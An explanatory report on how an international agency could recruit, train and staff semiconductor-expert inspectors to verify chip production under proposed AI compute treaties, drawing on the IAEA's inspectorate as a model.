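# Recruiting and training inspectors with semiconductor expertise for compute verification

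## Why chip factories might be inspected, and by whom

Compute verification means checking that states keep to agreed limits on the chips and computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI). No treaty sets such limits today, and no agency exists to check them, but researchers have proposed ways to do it. Several of their plans put inspectors inside the factories that make the chips. Few people outside the industry could tell from a visit whether a factory's managers had declared its output honestly. An inspection agency would have to find people who could, pay and train them, and persuade governments to let them in. The nearest model is the inspectorate of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

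### Why anyone would count chips

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised processors that run together for weeks or months. The total amount of arithmetic is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, so researchers often state proposed limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval for those above 10^22. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants a long halt to the most advanced AI development. Their ceiling is strict, since by their figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation to train.

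Computation can't be seen from outside a building, but the chips that perform it are physical objects. They are also expensive. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors cost about $500,000 in 2025. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for tracking the chips rather than searching for the secret data centres that house them. They reason that hidden data centres may be hard to find and that improvements in distributed training will let many separate sites work as one, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. They propose establishing where the chips are at a starting date, through declarations and visits or by monitoring the fabrication plants, and then keeping track of them with cameras or with security features on the chips themselves.

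The number of chips a country should have at the end of a year is the number it had at the start, plus those it made or imported, minus those it exported or destroyed under supervision. Inspectors can check most of these figures at data centres and ports, but the only direct evidence of how many chips were made is in the factory. If a factory makes more than its owner declares, the surplus will be missing from the records, and every later count at a declared data centre will still match them.

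Monitoring factories would not be enough by itself. Scher and colleagues also want governments to locate the chips that companies already own, because they are concerned with the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also note that better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. A fixed limit on computation therefore becomes less restrictive over time unless research slows too, so they would restrict research as well. Chip counting has these limits, but it still requires production figures.

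### What a fab and a scanner do

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that in modern plants measure 30 centimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch away or add material where the pattern allows, and repeat the cycle for dozens of layers over months. Technicians then test the chips, cut them apart and package them, often at another site. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside it in the same package.

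A lithography scanner projects the pattern. Light of a shorter wavelength lets it print a finer pattern in one pass. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nanometres or more, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV scanners. Scher and colleagues put the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the market for the most advanced processors at around 90 percent, and they think only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

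That concentration makes it hard to build an advanced fab in secret. A fab that misreports what it makes is the more likely problem, because a plant that makes smartphone processors can use some of the same processes to make AI chips.

A chip factory might need to divert only a small share of its output to help someone exceed a compute limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, working at half their peak rate in a low-precision number format, would need two years to reach that total. By the same arithmetic, 1,600 of them would need about a week. Assuming that a wafer holds 60 processors of that size, that half of them work, and that the fab processes 20,000 wafers a month, 1,600 processors would come from about 53 wafers, or 0.3 percent of one month's output. This estimate leaves out the losses that arise when many chips work together, and the cheat would still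 have to find the memory and get the packaging done. Even if the estimate is several times too low, the diversion is small compared with the normal number of defects and scrapped wafers. With a limit a hundred times higher, the same week of cheating would take about 5,300 wafers, more than a quarter of the month's output, and would be far harder to conceal in the records. The skill an agency needs in its inspectors therefore depends a good deal on where the negotiators set the limit.

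### What the proposals say about inspectors

Mauricio Baker drew lessons for AI treaties from nuclear arms control in a 2023 paper. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites Baker for the point that states are more likely to agree on rules they can reliably check. The 2024 paper then lists ten methods of checking, including inspection of chip factories.

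Inspectors at a chip factory could check which lithography scanners it has, since the presence of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines shows what kind of chip it could produce. They could also use the floor area and the number of scanners to estimate an upper bound on output. If states had agreed to build certain control mechanisms into their chips, inspectors could check sample chips for those mechanisms, perhaps midway through production. Inspectors could visit periodically or stay on site all the time.

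This is a sensible first sketch, and the bound on output would expose a plant much bigger than its declaration. It would not expose 53 wafers, because an upper bound limits how much a fab could have made but doesn't show how much it did make. Inferring chip type from scanners is also less reliable than it seems. Engineers can get finer patterns out of DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, so a fab with no EUV scanner may still make useful AI processors. To check more than capacity, an inspector has to understand the plant's own production data well enough to question its accuracy.

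For fabs, Wasil and colleagues refer only to "national or international inspectors", without describing their professional background or how they would be recruited. They think visits to AI developers would require people with specialised expertise in AI, and nothing in their account suggests that inspecting a fab would require less specialised knowledge.

Scher and Thiergart describe international inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras. A careful generalist could learn that work. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to help verify claims about chip production, but an interviewer who cannot follow a process engineer's answer will learn little from either.

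The 2025 MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues contains the most institutional detail. It would create a Coalition Technical Body with a division for "Chip Tracking and Manufacturing Safeguards". An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would appoint the body's head and adopt its budget, and either country could veto the body's decisions. Article VI extends monitoring from the fabrication of processors and memory through testing and packaging to final assembly, so inspectors who knew only lithography would lack the expertise for much of the job. The technical body would coordinate the monitoring, but negotiators would still have to write the annex that sets out the methods.

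Article VI does not specify whose employees would enter the fabs. For large training runs, the same draft requires inspectors representing the United States and China to be physically present and approve the run in writing, and either side may refuse. Those inspectors represent their countries, unlike the IAEA's, who are international civil servants. If the same arrangement applied to fabs, each power would have to find its own chip engineers and then get the other to admit them.

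Under the draft, production of AI chips stops wherever monitoring is not feasible or not in place. An agency short of qualified inspectors would therefore keep factories idle as well as miss violations, and the factories' owners and governments would press it to certify plants it had not properly examined. Even a complete ban on new AI chips, which Scher and colleagues discuss as a fallback, would require inspectors to confirm that fabs were making only other kinds of chip.

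Scher and colleagues think the supply chain would be "relatively easy to monitor", and they have a strong case on the number of sites. They also say that finished AI chips are easy to recognise by their large memory and their circuits for matrix multiplication. Yet they concede elsewhere in the draft that a chip's function is hard to tell from its outward characteristics. For this reason they do not simply copy the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors stood at a factory gate and weighed or x-rayed the vehicles that came out. Wafers would also be easier to hide than a missile stage, which is too big for a van. Fifty wafers would fit in two or three carrying cases, and inspectors could not recognise them by their memory, which is attached later.

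### Where governments stand in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about counting chips. China announced a dialogue on AI safety as a formal result of the two presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026, while the United States at first issued no parallel statement (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*). Delegations discussed AI again alongside trade in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"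 dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other to serious incidents. His account, carried by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), included neither limits on computing power nor inspections.

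Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks contains this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

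An unwritten promise with no means of checking it is far from a treaty that opens fabs to foreign inspectors, and American chip policy is moving in another direction. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The outside checks his administration supports are domestic. American AI companies agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

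Researchers from the two sides have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, was written by twelve Chinese and Western researchers. They distinguish verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and they say that workable arrangements will require more research and testing, and engagement with public authorities and industry. The paper does not commit either government to anything, but it shows that specialists in both countries can write about verification together. An inspectorate would need some of that cooperation long before it hired anyone.

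### What an inspector would have to be

If there were the political will to inspect fabs, an inspector would have to meet four conditions to be of any use.

A generalist inspector trained in records, seals, sampling and interviews, but without fab experience, could count lithography scanners and compare serial numbers. An agency would probably need a process specialist, someone who has worked as an engineer on lithography or another step of chip production, to notice that a few dozen wafers were missing from the factory's records.

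Such a person must also be willing and legally free to leave or interrupt a career in an industry that hires for the same skills.

Inspectors' independence is harder to secure here than in most fields because the supply chain is so concentrated, which also makes it easy to watch. Nearly everyone with firsthand knowledge of EUV scanners gained it at ASML, at one of its few customers or suppliers, or at a research institute that works with them. The agency would be sending people to inspect their former employers or their former employers' rivals.

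Finally, the inspected state has to accept the inspector. Governments can reject individuals they distrust, as Iran did with the IAEA's most experienced enrichment inspectors, and an engineer with enough expertise to detect cheating could also steal secrets. Taiwan complicates this further because it is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities through a three-way agreement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Their draft includes American and Chinese vetoes, so inspectors at TSMC's fabs might need to be acceptable to Taipei, Washington and Beijing.

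## How the IAEA recruits and keeps its inspectors

The IAEA has hired people to inspect sensitive plants since 1957, and its staffing record is the best available guide to how fast a chip inspectorate could grow and how long its inspectors might stay. The published numbers can be misleading, though, because officials and journalists use the word "inspector" for several different groups.

### How many inspectors there are

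The IAEA's system of checks, called safeguards, began with a staff of eight. *The IAEA and its Safeguards System* (Zahradnik, 2011) gives a staff of 56 for 1969 and 282 for 1979. The staff grew fivefold in that decade, but by an average of only about 23 people a year. Much of the growth followed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

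A chip agency might not have that long, since the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would keep plants idle until they are monitored. But the agency would have far fewer sites to cover than the IAEA, which would help.

At the end of 2008 the IAEA's Department of Safeguards had 564 professionals. Of these, 246 worked in the operations divisions, which carry out inspections, as inspectors approved by the IAEA's Board of Governors. Another 108 professionals in the support divisions were available to inspect when needed.

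The most recent official figure that counts inspectors separately from other staff seems to be in the IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022). Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, wrote there that around 870 people worked in the safeguards department and that a core group of about 275 inspectors regularly went to sites. The 275 excludes the department's analysts, laboratory staff and technicians, and probably also the support staff who inspect only occasionally.

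Other published counts are much higher. *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification*, by department head Massimo Aparo, gives a figure of more than 900 people from 95 countries, which includes everyone who contributes to verification. The Korea Times opinion article *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) refers to some 800 inspectors, which is almost certainly also a count of the whole department. The 350 in heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* may include support staff who can inspect, since the two groups totalled 354 in 2008. A planner who took 800 as the number of inspectors would overestimate the IAEA's field force about threefold.

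The core group of inspectors has hardly grown since 2008, from 246 to about 275, while the number of facilities and other locations under safeguards rose from 1,131 to more than 1,300. There were between four and five sites per inspector then, and there are now.

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and "locations outside facilities", which are places such as universities and hospitals that hold small amounts of nuclear material. Zahradnik gives 2,036 inspections for 2008, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the newer one also includes visits to check a plant's design and short-notice visits to other buildings. For 2025, El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* gives almost 3,000 activities and more than 1,400 sites.

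Inspectors spend most of the year away from those sites. In 2023 they spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 51 days for each of 275 inspectors. This is a rough estimate, since it divides field days from 2023 by a headcount from 2022 and ignores any days worked by support staff. An IAEA article from around 2010 puts the upper end at 100 travel days a year. For the rest of the year, inspectors prepare visits, compare states' declarations with laboratory results and satellite images, review camera footage and write reports.

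The department also has about two other employees for every core inspector. A chip agency would need staff besides its inspectors too, for instance to take sample processors apart or search a fab's production data for anomalies. The ratio it would need is uncertain, but it would be badly short of staff if it budgeted only for inspectors.

### From the vacancy notice to the first inspection

For its early 2025 intake, the IAEA advertised for inspectors at grade P-3, the third of five professional grades. It used a single notice to fill many posts across its three regional operations divisions and its Office for Verification in Iran, so candidates applied to become inspectors rather than to fill a specific post.

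She had to show knowledge or experience of the nuclear fuel cycle "or related activities", and experience of writing analytical reports in English. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium, through enriching it and making fuel, to running reactors and dealing with the waste. The agency treated earlier work in safeguards, inspection or similar verification as an asset, not a requirement.

Our engineer would have faced stiff competition. Professional vacancies across the IAEA drew an average of 142 applications each between June 2023 and June 2025, though the average for inspector posts may differ. The agency's recruiters visit member states that invite them and coach local candidates on the selection process and interviews. Because inspectors may work near radioactive material, our engineer would also have needed medical clearance.

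Her group of recruits would then have joined the agency together in February or March and begun a training programme. After training and a period of mentoring, she could take charge of the agency's work at a particular site or in a particular country. Before she could inspect any plant, the state concerned would also have had to accept her by name, through a procedure called designation.

The 13 recruits on the course described in the IAEA's article of about 2010 had backgrounds like hers. One was a physicist from Mexico's nuclear regulator, another had worked for British Nuclear Fuels, and a third had spent 20 years as a safety engineer at Indonesia's atomic energy agency. Therese Renis, an experienced inspector who taught on the course, said the agency did not expect any candidate to have every skill and looked for people who would complement its existing teams.

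The IAEA hires people who know the industry and teaches them to inspect. A chip agency should probably do the same, because someone with a technical degree can learn to apply seals and audit records in a few months, but learning what a normal scrap rate looks like on an advanced production line takes longer.

The shared job notice would be harder for a chip agency to copy. It works for the IAEA because most of its inspectors do broadly similar jobs and visit broadly similar plants. A chip agency would be smaller and would need specific numbers of people who know lithography, etching, and how to stack and package high-bandwidth memory. A general notice might attract a dozen lithography engineers and nobody who understands packaging, so the agency would have to advertise for each specialty separately.

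A yearly intake lets the agency train a whole group at once, but a post that falls vacant just after the course starts may stay empty for most of a year. An engineer with another offer from a chipmaker may not wait for the next course, though an applicant with a secure government job can.

### Contracts and rotation

The IAEA's Statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum. Regular professional staff therefore hold fixed-term contracts of at least a year. A first contract usually runs for three years. Under the agency's rotation policy, most professionals leave after about seven years, though the agency makes exceptions.

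The policy brings in new people and also spreads posts among member states. According to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), member states have asked the Director General to use openings created by retirement and rotation to recruit from countries with few or no staff at the agency.

Inspectors seem to stay much longer than seven years on average. If all 250 inspectors employed around 2010 had left after seven years, the agency would have needed about 36 new ones a year, but it trained 13. At that rate, inspectors would have to stay about 19 years on average to keep the numbers steady. This estimate rests on a single intake, which may have been unusually small, and some inspectors may have moved from other parts of the department. Even so, the gap is too wide for a strict seven-year rule to be plausible.

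Staffing figures for the whole agency also suggest that exceptions are common. In June 2025, only 83 of 1,136 regular professionals, or 7 percent, were on a contract that the agency had marked as their last. If everyone left after seven years and spent the last two on a final contract, the share would be closer to 29 percent.

A chip agency would have good reasons to want shorter stays. Chipmakers introduce a new process generation every two or three years, so an engineer who left a fab in 2027 would be out of date in some respects by 2034. Short contracts might also attract people who would never leave industry permanently. But inspectors who expect to need a job at a chip company in a few years have a reason to avoid antagonizing those companies. Short stays also waste training, since an agency that enforced a seven-year limit would have to replace a seventh of its inspectors each year.

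The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists the work for which the Department of Safeguards wants outside help, including preserving "critical institutional knowledge" as staff leave. The department also wants to make better use of what its current employees know.

### Vacancies, departures and money

The IAEA's August 2025 staffing report covers regular professional staff across the whole agency, including those who work on reactor safety, cancer treatment and administration. Its figures are therefore only a rough guide to inspectors.

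Between June 2023 and June 2025 the agency made 175 appointments to regular posts, while 249 staff left. Departures ran at about 11 percent of the professional staff a year. By the end of the period 199 of 1,335 posts were vacant, compared with 144 of 1,334 two years earlier. (The number of filled posts fell by 54, although departures exceeded appointments by 74. The agency gives no explanation for the difference.)

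Vacancies rose even though plenty of people were willing to work in Vienna. The IAEA says it delayed recruitment for a number of posts because of budget constraints.

The 142 applications per vacancy overstate the choice that managers have. Of 8,157 applications from countries with few or no staff at the agency, 131 (1.6 percent) led to a recommendation, and about four in ten of those recommended received an offer. If applicants from other countries did equally well, a typical vacancy would produce two or three recommended candidates, though the true rate for other countries could well be higher. The IAEA also makes special efforts to reach "niche professionals in hard-to-recruit areas", and fab engineers would surely fit that description for a chip agency.

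Retirement is the easiest staff loss to foresee. Across the IAEA, 78 professionals will reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027, including 30 in the Department of Safeguards. The agency doesn't say how many of those 30 are inspectors. Even if only half are, replacing them would take more than one intake of the size it trained around 2010.

Most departures are hard to predict. The IAEA expects 360 of its professionals to leave over seven years because they will retire or already hold a final contract. If departures continue at the pace of the last two years, more than 850 will leave in that time. The rest would resign or reach the end of contracts that the agency might have renewed. A chip agency should expect more of these unpredictable departures, because more employers would compete for its engineers than for nuclear accountants.

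The IAEA's finances have worsened since the staffing report. The United States and China together owe 45 percent of its annual budget, according to The Korea Times, and both have increasingly paid late. Grossi said in June 2026 that the agency would not be able to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. Aparo says in World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint* that the environment for verification is more financially strained than ever.

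A chip inspectorate would probably depend on the same two governments. Even without the vetoes in the draft by Scher and colleagues, either government could weaken the inspectorate by paying late, without openly breaking the treaty. The agency would then freeze recruitment, as the IAEA has done, and the people with the best offers elsewhere would leave first. A reserve large enough to cover salaries for a year or two, paid in before inspections began, might protect the agency.

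### Where would the recruits come from?

The IAEA's way of hiring depends on other organisations employing people with nuclear expertise. The standard safeguards agreement requires a state to keep a national system that accounts for its nuclear material, so governments employ people who measure, record and report that material and who meet IAEA inspectors as part of their ordinary work. Public laboratories and state-owned fuel companies employ many more who understand how the material is processed. A job at the IAEA is a natural next step for people from these organisations, and their old employers may be glad to have them back afterwards.

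Governments also lend people to the IAEA. Twenty-three countries and the European Commission run safeguards support programmes that can provide experts at no cost to the agency. Sixteen countries have arrangements to pay for their young nationals to work at the IAEA as junior professional officers, and 57 such officers served between mid-2023 and mid-2025.

The chip industry has no real equivalent. Private companies own nearly all the advanced fabs, and no government employs officials to keep a national account of wafers. Some public or publicly supported institutes do have engineers with relevant skills. Imec in Belgium, CEA-Leti in France and the Industrial Technology Research Institute in Taiwan develop chip processes, and the first two run pilot lines to test them. Their engineers understand the individual steps of production. But a research line handles few wafers and constantly changes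 its recipes, so its staff may have little sense of what is normal in a plant that makes 20,000 wafers a month.

Government bodies that deal with chips for other purposes might supply a few recruits. Export-control officers know who buys which machines, although few of them have worked in a fab. The US defence department's Defense Microelectronics Activity accredits suppliers of chips for military equipment. Its staff are perhaps the closest existing equivalent to fab inspectors, but they check whether a supplier can be trusted with sensitive work, not how many chips it makes. China would also be unlikely to welcome them.

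The IAEA finds it hard to recruit outside its usual fields, even though it is well known and nearly 70 years old. Its Department of Safeguards now seeks outside support for, among other things, attracting qualified people from sectors, such as technology, "not traditionally related to safeguards".

The department also lacks deep expertise in gas centrifuge plants, the nuclear plants that most resemble fabs. These plants enrich uranium in fast-spinning machines whose designs are closely guarded by their owners, and only a few companies and governments know how to build such a plant. The department wants to improve its staff's expertise on these plants, and it counts better safeguards for enrichment among the 17 capabilities that most need outside support. If such knowledge is scarce at the IAEA, which can draw on public nuclear bodies worldwide, it would be even scarcer at a new chip agency.

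States could create the missing workforce. A chip treaty might require each country with fabs to set up a national office that kept wafer accounts and checked them before the international inspectors arrived. The IAEA already supports the nuclear equivalents of these offices. In 2020 it launched COMPASS, a programme to strengthen national safeguards authorities, and in 2024 it began a new round with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. National chip offices would in time produce people with the right mix of technical and accounting skills, but they would first have to compete with the international agency for engineers.

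For the first several years, then, most process specialists would have to come straight from chipmakers and toolmakers. The agency would also have to set stricter requirements for them than the IAEA sets for its recruits. The IAEA can ask for "knowledge of the fuel cycle or related activities" because so many of its applicants have spent years at nuclear plants and regulators. A similar requirement for knowledge of chipmaking would attract many physics graduates and equipment salespeople, so the agency would do better to require several years of work in a high-volume fab.

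## What fab inspectors would do and how many would be needed

Published plans for AI treaties only outline the work inspectors would do inside a fab. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for enforcing such treaties. Six would track chip production, but only three would send inspectors into the fabs. An agency would need a fuller list of tasks before it could decide whom to hire.

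The best starting point is an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The owner of a declared fab could under-report what its machines make. To catch this, Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines, watching for undeclared purchases of materials and checking what leaves the fab. The owner could also install extra machines, so he would have inspectors look for those and for hidden rooms. He offers the list to show that methods from nuclear arms control could work for chips, not as a policy recommendation.

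Inspectors could concentrate on declared plants for now, since Koopmanschap and Barten also judge a secret fab for the most advanced AI chips infeasible today. Most of the work at a declared plant consists of five tasks: counting the scanners, comparing the building with its declared design, reading the machines' logs, reconciling the wafers started with the chips shipped, and testing sample chips. Generalists and process specialists could not do all of this alone. Some tasks need an equipment engineer, who knows how the machines fit together and wear out, and others need a factory-data analyst, who knows the databases in which a fab records every wafer's movements. The obvious candidates for the equipment role are field service engineers, whom toolmakers employ to install and repair machines in customers' fabs.

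### Scanners and buildings

A generalist could walk the production floor with a list of serial numbers and check each scanner against the owner's declaration and the toolmaker's sales records. The number of scanners is manageable, since ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives sales of 535 systems of all kinds for the year. Older DUV scanners would take more work, because companies resell them and ASML has competitors in DUV.

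The model of EUV scanner matters as well as the number, because some models expose more wafers an hour than others. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, the NXE:3600D, which ASML released in 2023, exposes at least 160 wafers an hour, and its successor, the NXE:3800E, at least 220. Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* records ASML's managers giving investors the same two figures.

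Suppose a fab declares five of the older EUV scanners. If each runs 70 percent of the time and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures (both figures are assumptions), the fab can make about 20,000 wafers a month. If the scanners are really the newer model with false nameplates, it can make almost 28,000. A generalist who counted five scanners would report nothing wrong, but an equipment engineer would probably recognise the newer model from its parts.

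Even an accurate count of scanners gives only a rough idea of a fab's capacity, because a scanner runs more slowly on layers that need more light. A process specialist would therefore have to estimate the throughput for each product.

Checking the building is mostly a job for generalists. The IAEA makes a similar annual check at most of the nuclear facilities it covers, comparing what inspectors see with the design information the state submitted. In a fab, generalists could measure rooms and look for new walls, and software could compare laser scans from one visit to the next. An equipment engineer could tell whether a machine the owner described as idle still had its gas, power and cooling connected.

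The process specialist would check the fab's mix of machines, since a fab with far more etchers than its declared product requires may be printing finer patterns than it reports.

A closed fab would need much less attention. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has stopped operating.

### Logs

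A scanner's log typically records when the scanner exposed each batch of wafers, how much light it used and which mask (the plate that carries the pattern for one layer). A generalist could check that the logs cover every machine and every day. A factory-data analyst would look for deleted entries and reset clocks.

Maintenance logs provide a separate check. Parts of the laser in a DUV scanner wear out with use, so an equipment engineer could compare their replacement dates with the number of exposures the fab declared. If a scanner used three years' worth of parts in two years, that would need an explanation, though the cause might just be a bad batch.

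Software could read much of the log data, because searching millions of entries for gaps and impossible sequences is ordinary data analysis. A current AI model could probably write the checks and explain the results to a generalist. But nobody seems to have published a test of this on real fab logs, so any estimate of how many inspectors AI could replace is a guess. Governments still describe AI's use in nuclear safeguards as a future possibility. In June 2026, for example, Japan's delegation welcomed AI's "potential contribution" to the IAEA's work (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*).

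Automation might also make inspections easier for companies to accept. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes automated analysis of data from researchers' work devices, so that inspectors can check compliance while protecting researchers' privacy. Fab owners might likewise prefer to show their production recipes to a program than to a rival's former employee. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could check complex claims without revealing the underlying data, but they say this depends on favourable developments in AI.

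An AI system could still check only the records that the owner supplied, and the owner could use AI to write false logs that agreed with one another. The agency would therefore need measurements that the owner doesn't control, such as those from Baker's instruments on the machines.

### Wafer accounts

Inspectors would reconcile wafers with chips by taking stock. The wafers in process at the beginning of the month, plus those the fab started during it, should equal those it finished or scrapped plus those still in process at the end. Inspectors would do a similar count of the chips through testing and packaging.

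*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry to which chipmakers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales. Inspectors could compare those reports with the fab's own accounts. They would also need reliable totals under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because it would let the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year.

Generalists could do the arithmetic, count sealed boxes and compare the number of blank wafers bought with the number started. The factory-data analyst would make sure the inspectors were seeing the database that runs the fab and not a copy prepared for visitors. A process specialist would judge whether the reported losses were believable. A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month and scraps 2 percent loses 400, and the 53 wafers that could supply 1,600 AI processors would be easy to hide among them.

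Individual chips are even easier to hide. If a fab processes 20,000 wafers a month, with 60 processors on each wafer and half of them working, it makes 600,000 good processors a month. The owner could divert 1,600 of them by recording them as faulty, which would lower the declared share of working chips from 50 percent to about 49.9 percent. The true share probably varies by more than that from week to week, so even a specialist could not detect the diversion from these figures.

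Inspectors could counter this by counting and sealing the rejects, retesting a random sample and watching the owner destroy the rest. Generalists could do nearly all of this work with a test machine and some training, so addressing a subtle form of cheating doesn't always require a specialist.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that chip tracking doesn't fundamentally break down as a treaty's limit on computation falls, although they accept that obtaining enough chips illegally becomes easier. Their argument works for chips the agency has registered. But if a maker records a working chip as scrap before anyone registers it, the agency can't track it, and the lower the limit, the fewer such chips a cheat needs.

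### Sample chips

To check that AI chips follow an approved design or contain an agreed control mechanism, inspectors would test a sample. Baker gives a formula for its size. If M chips out of N break the rule, one random pick misses them with probability 1 − M/N, and n independent picks all miss them with probability (1 − M/N)^n. For a probability p of finding at least one, inspectors need

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

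chips at each check. To have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,600 illegal processors among 600,000, they would have to test 863. If the treaty's limit were a hundred times higher, a cheat would need 160,000 illegal processors, and a sample of eight would be enough.

This works only for chips still in the fab or its stores, because inspectors can't sample chips the owner has already taken away.

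Generalist inspectors could use random numbers to choose the chips, then seal them and take them to a laboratory. The laboratory would need people who design chips or analyse chip failures, and few lithography engineers have done either. Destroying 863 finished processors would cost about $27 million at the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000 each, so most tests would have to leave the chip intact. Unpackaged chips would be much cheaper to cut open.

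Image recognition should help with the testing. *From Talent Shortage to Workforce Excellence in the CHIPS Act Era* (2023) described X-ray examination of circuit boards as manual work that relied heavily on experts, but noted that optical inspection was moving towards machine learning. The software has improved in the three years since.

Wasil and colleagues suggest sampling chips midway through production, which would make it harder to swap an illegal chip for a legal one at the end. But a half-made chip may not yet contain the mechanism that inspectors are looking for, so a process specialist would have to say which layers should already be there.

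### A false declaration that adds up

Suppose a fab with only DUV scanners declares that it starts 20,000 wafers a month, all of them for chips that control car systems, and that each wafer needs 40 exposures. In fact 1,000 of the wafers carry AI processors. Their finest patterns are too small for a DUV scanner to print in one pass, so the fab divides each of those patterns among several masks, and these wafers need 80 exposures. The owner reports the 1,000 wafers as scrapped. (The exposure counts are assumptions, chosen to keep the example simple.)

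A generalist would find the right number of scanners. The fab bought 20,000 blank wafers and shipped 19,000, and the owner says the other 1,000 were scrapped because of a faulty machine. The logs contain 840,000 exposures, 40,000 more than the declaration implies, but the owner can attribute the excess to rework. When a pattern prints out of line, engineers strip off the light-sensitive film and expose the wafer again, and every fab does some of this. If a DUV scanner handles 250 wafers an hour (another assumption), the extra 40,000 exposures would take one machine about a week.

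A lithography engineer would ask to see the order of the steps. In ordinary rework, a wafer goes back to the scanner with the same mask, without being etched in between, but the hidden wafers were etched and then went back with a different mask. The engineer would also wonder why the fab had put 1,000 faulty wafers through 80 exposures each before scrapping them, and why a car chip needed its layers aligned so precisely.

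If a quarter of the processors on those wafers worked, the owner would gain 15,000 a month. Each would be slower than an H100, but 15,000 is about nine times the number of H100s needed to exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a week.

The fab's owner could falsify the mask numbers in the scanner logs, but would then have to make the records of the etchers, measuring machines and mask store match. Several companies make that equipment. Falsifying all these records would be possible, especially with help from AI, but it would take more people and create more chances for a mistake or a whistleblower.

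Once a specialist has seen this trick, a programmer can write a check for it. The program would flag any wafer that returned to the scanner after etching to have the same layer exposed with a different mask, and a generalist could run it every month. Specialists would have to revise the program as owners found ways around it, but they could do this without visiting every fab. The agency might therefore get more from a few very good specialists at headquarters than from an average one on every team.

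### How many inspectors?

An agency can estimate its staff by dividing the work at the sites by the time each inspector can spend there:

inspectors = sites × visits a year × team size × days per visit / field days per inspector

Suppose there are 30 sites, each visited 12 times a year by a team of four for five days, and each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field. The work would then require 30 × 12 × 4 × 5 / 100 = 72 inspectors. If each team has one process specialist, 18 of the 72 would be specialists. All five inputs are assumptions, so these totals are only illustrative.

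Thirty sites is a guess. The two or three plants that make most AI chips would be too few, since inspectors would also need to visit memory, testing and packaging sites. At the high end, Baker notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern fabs, which puts their total below 80. An agreement meant to catch the car-chip fab in the example would need to cover many of those.

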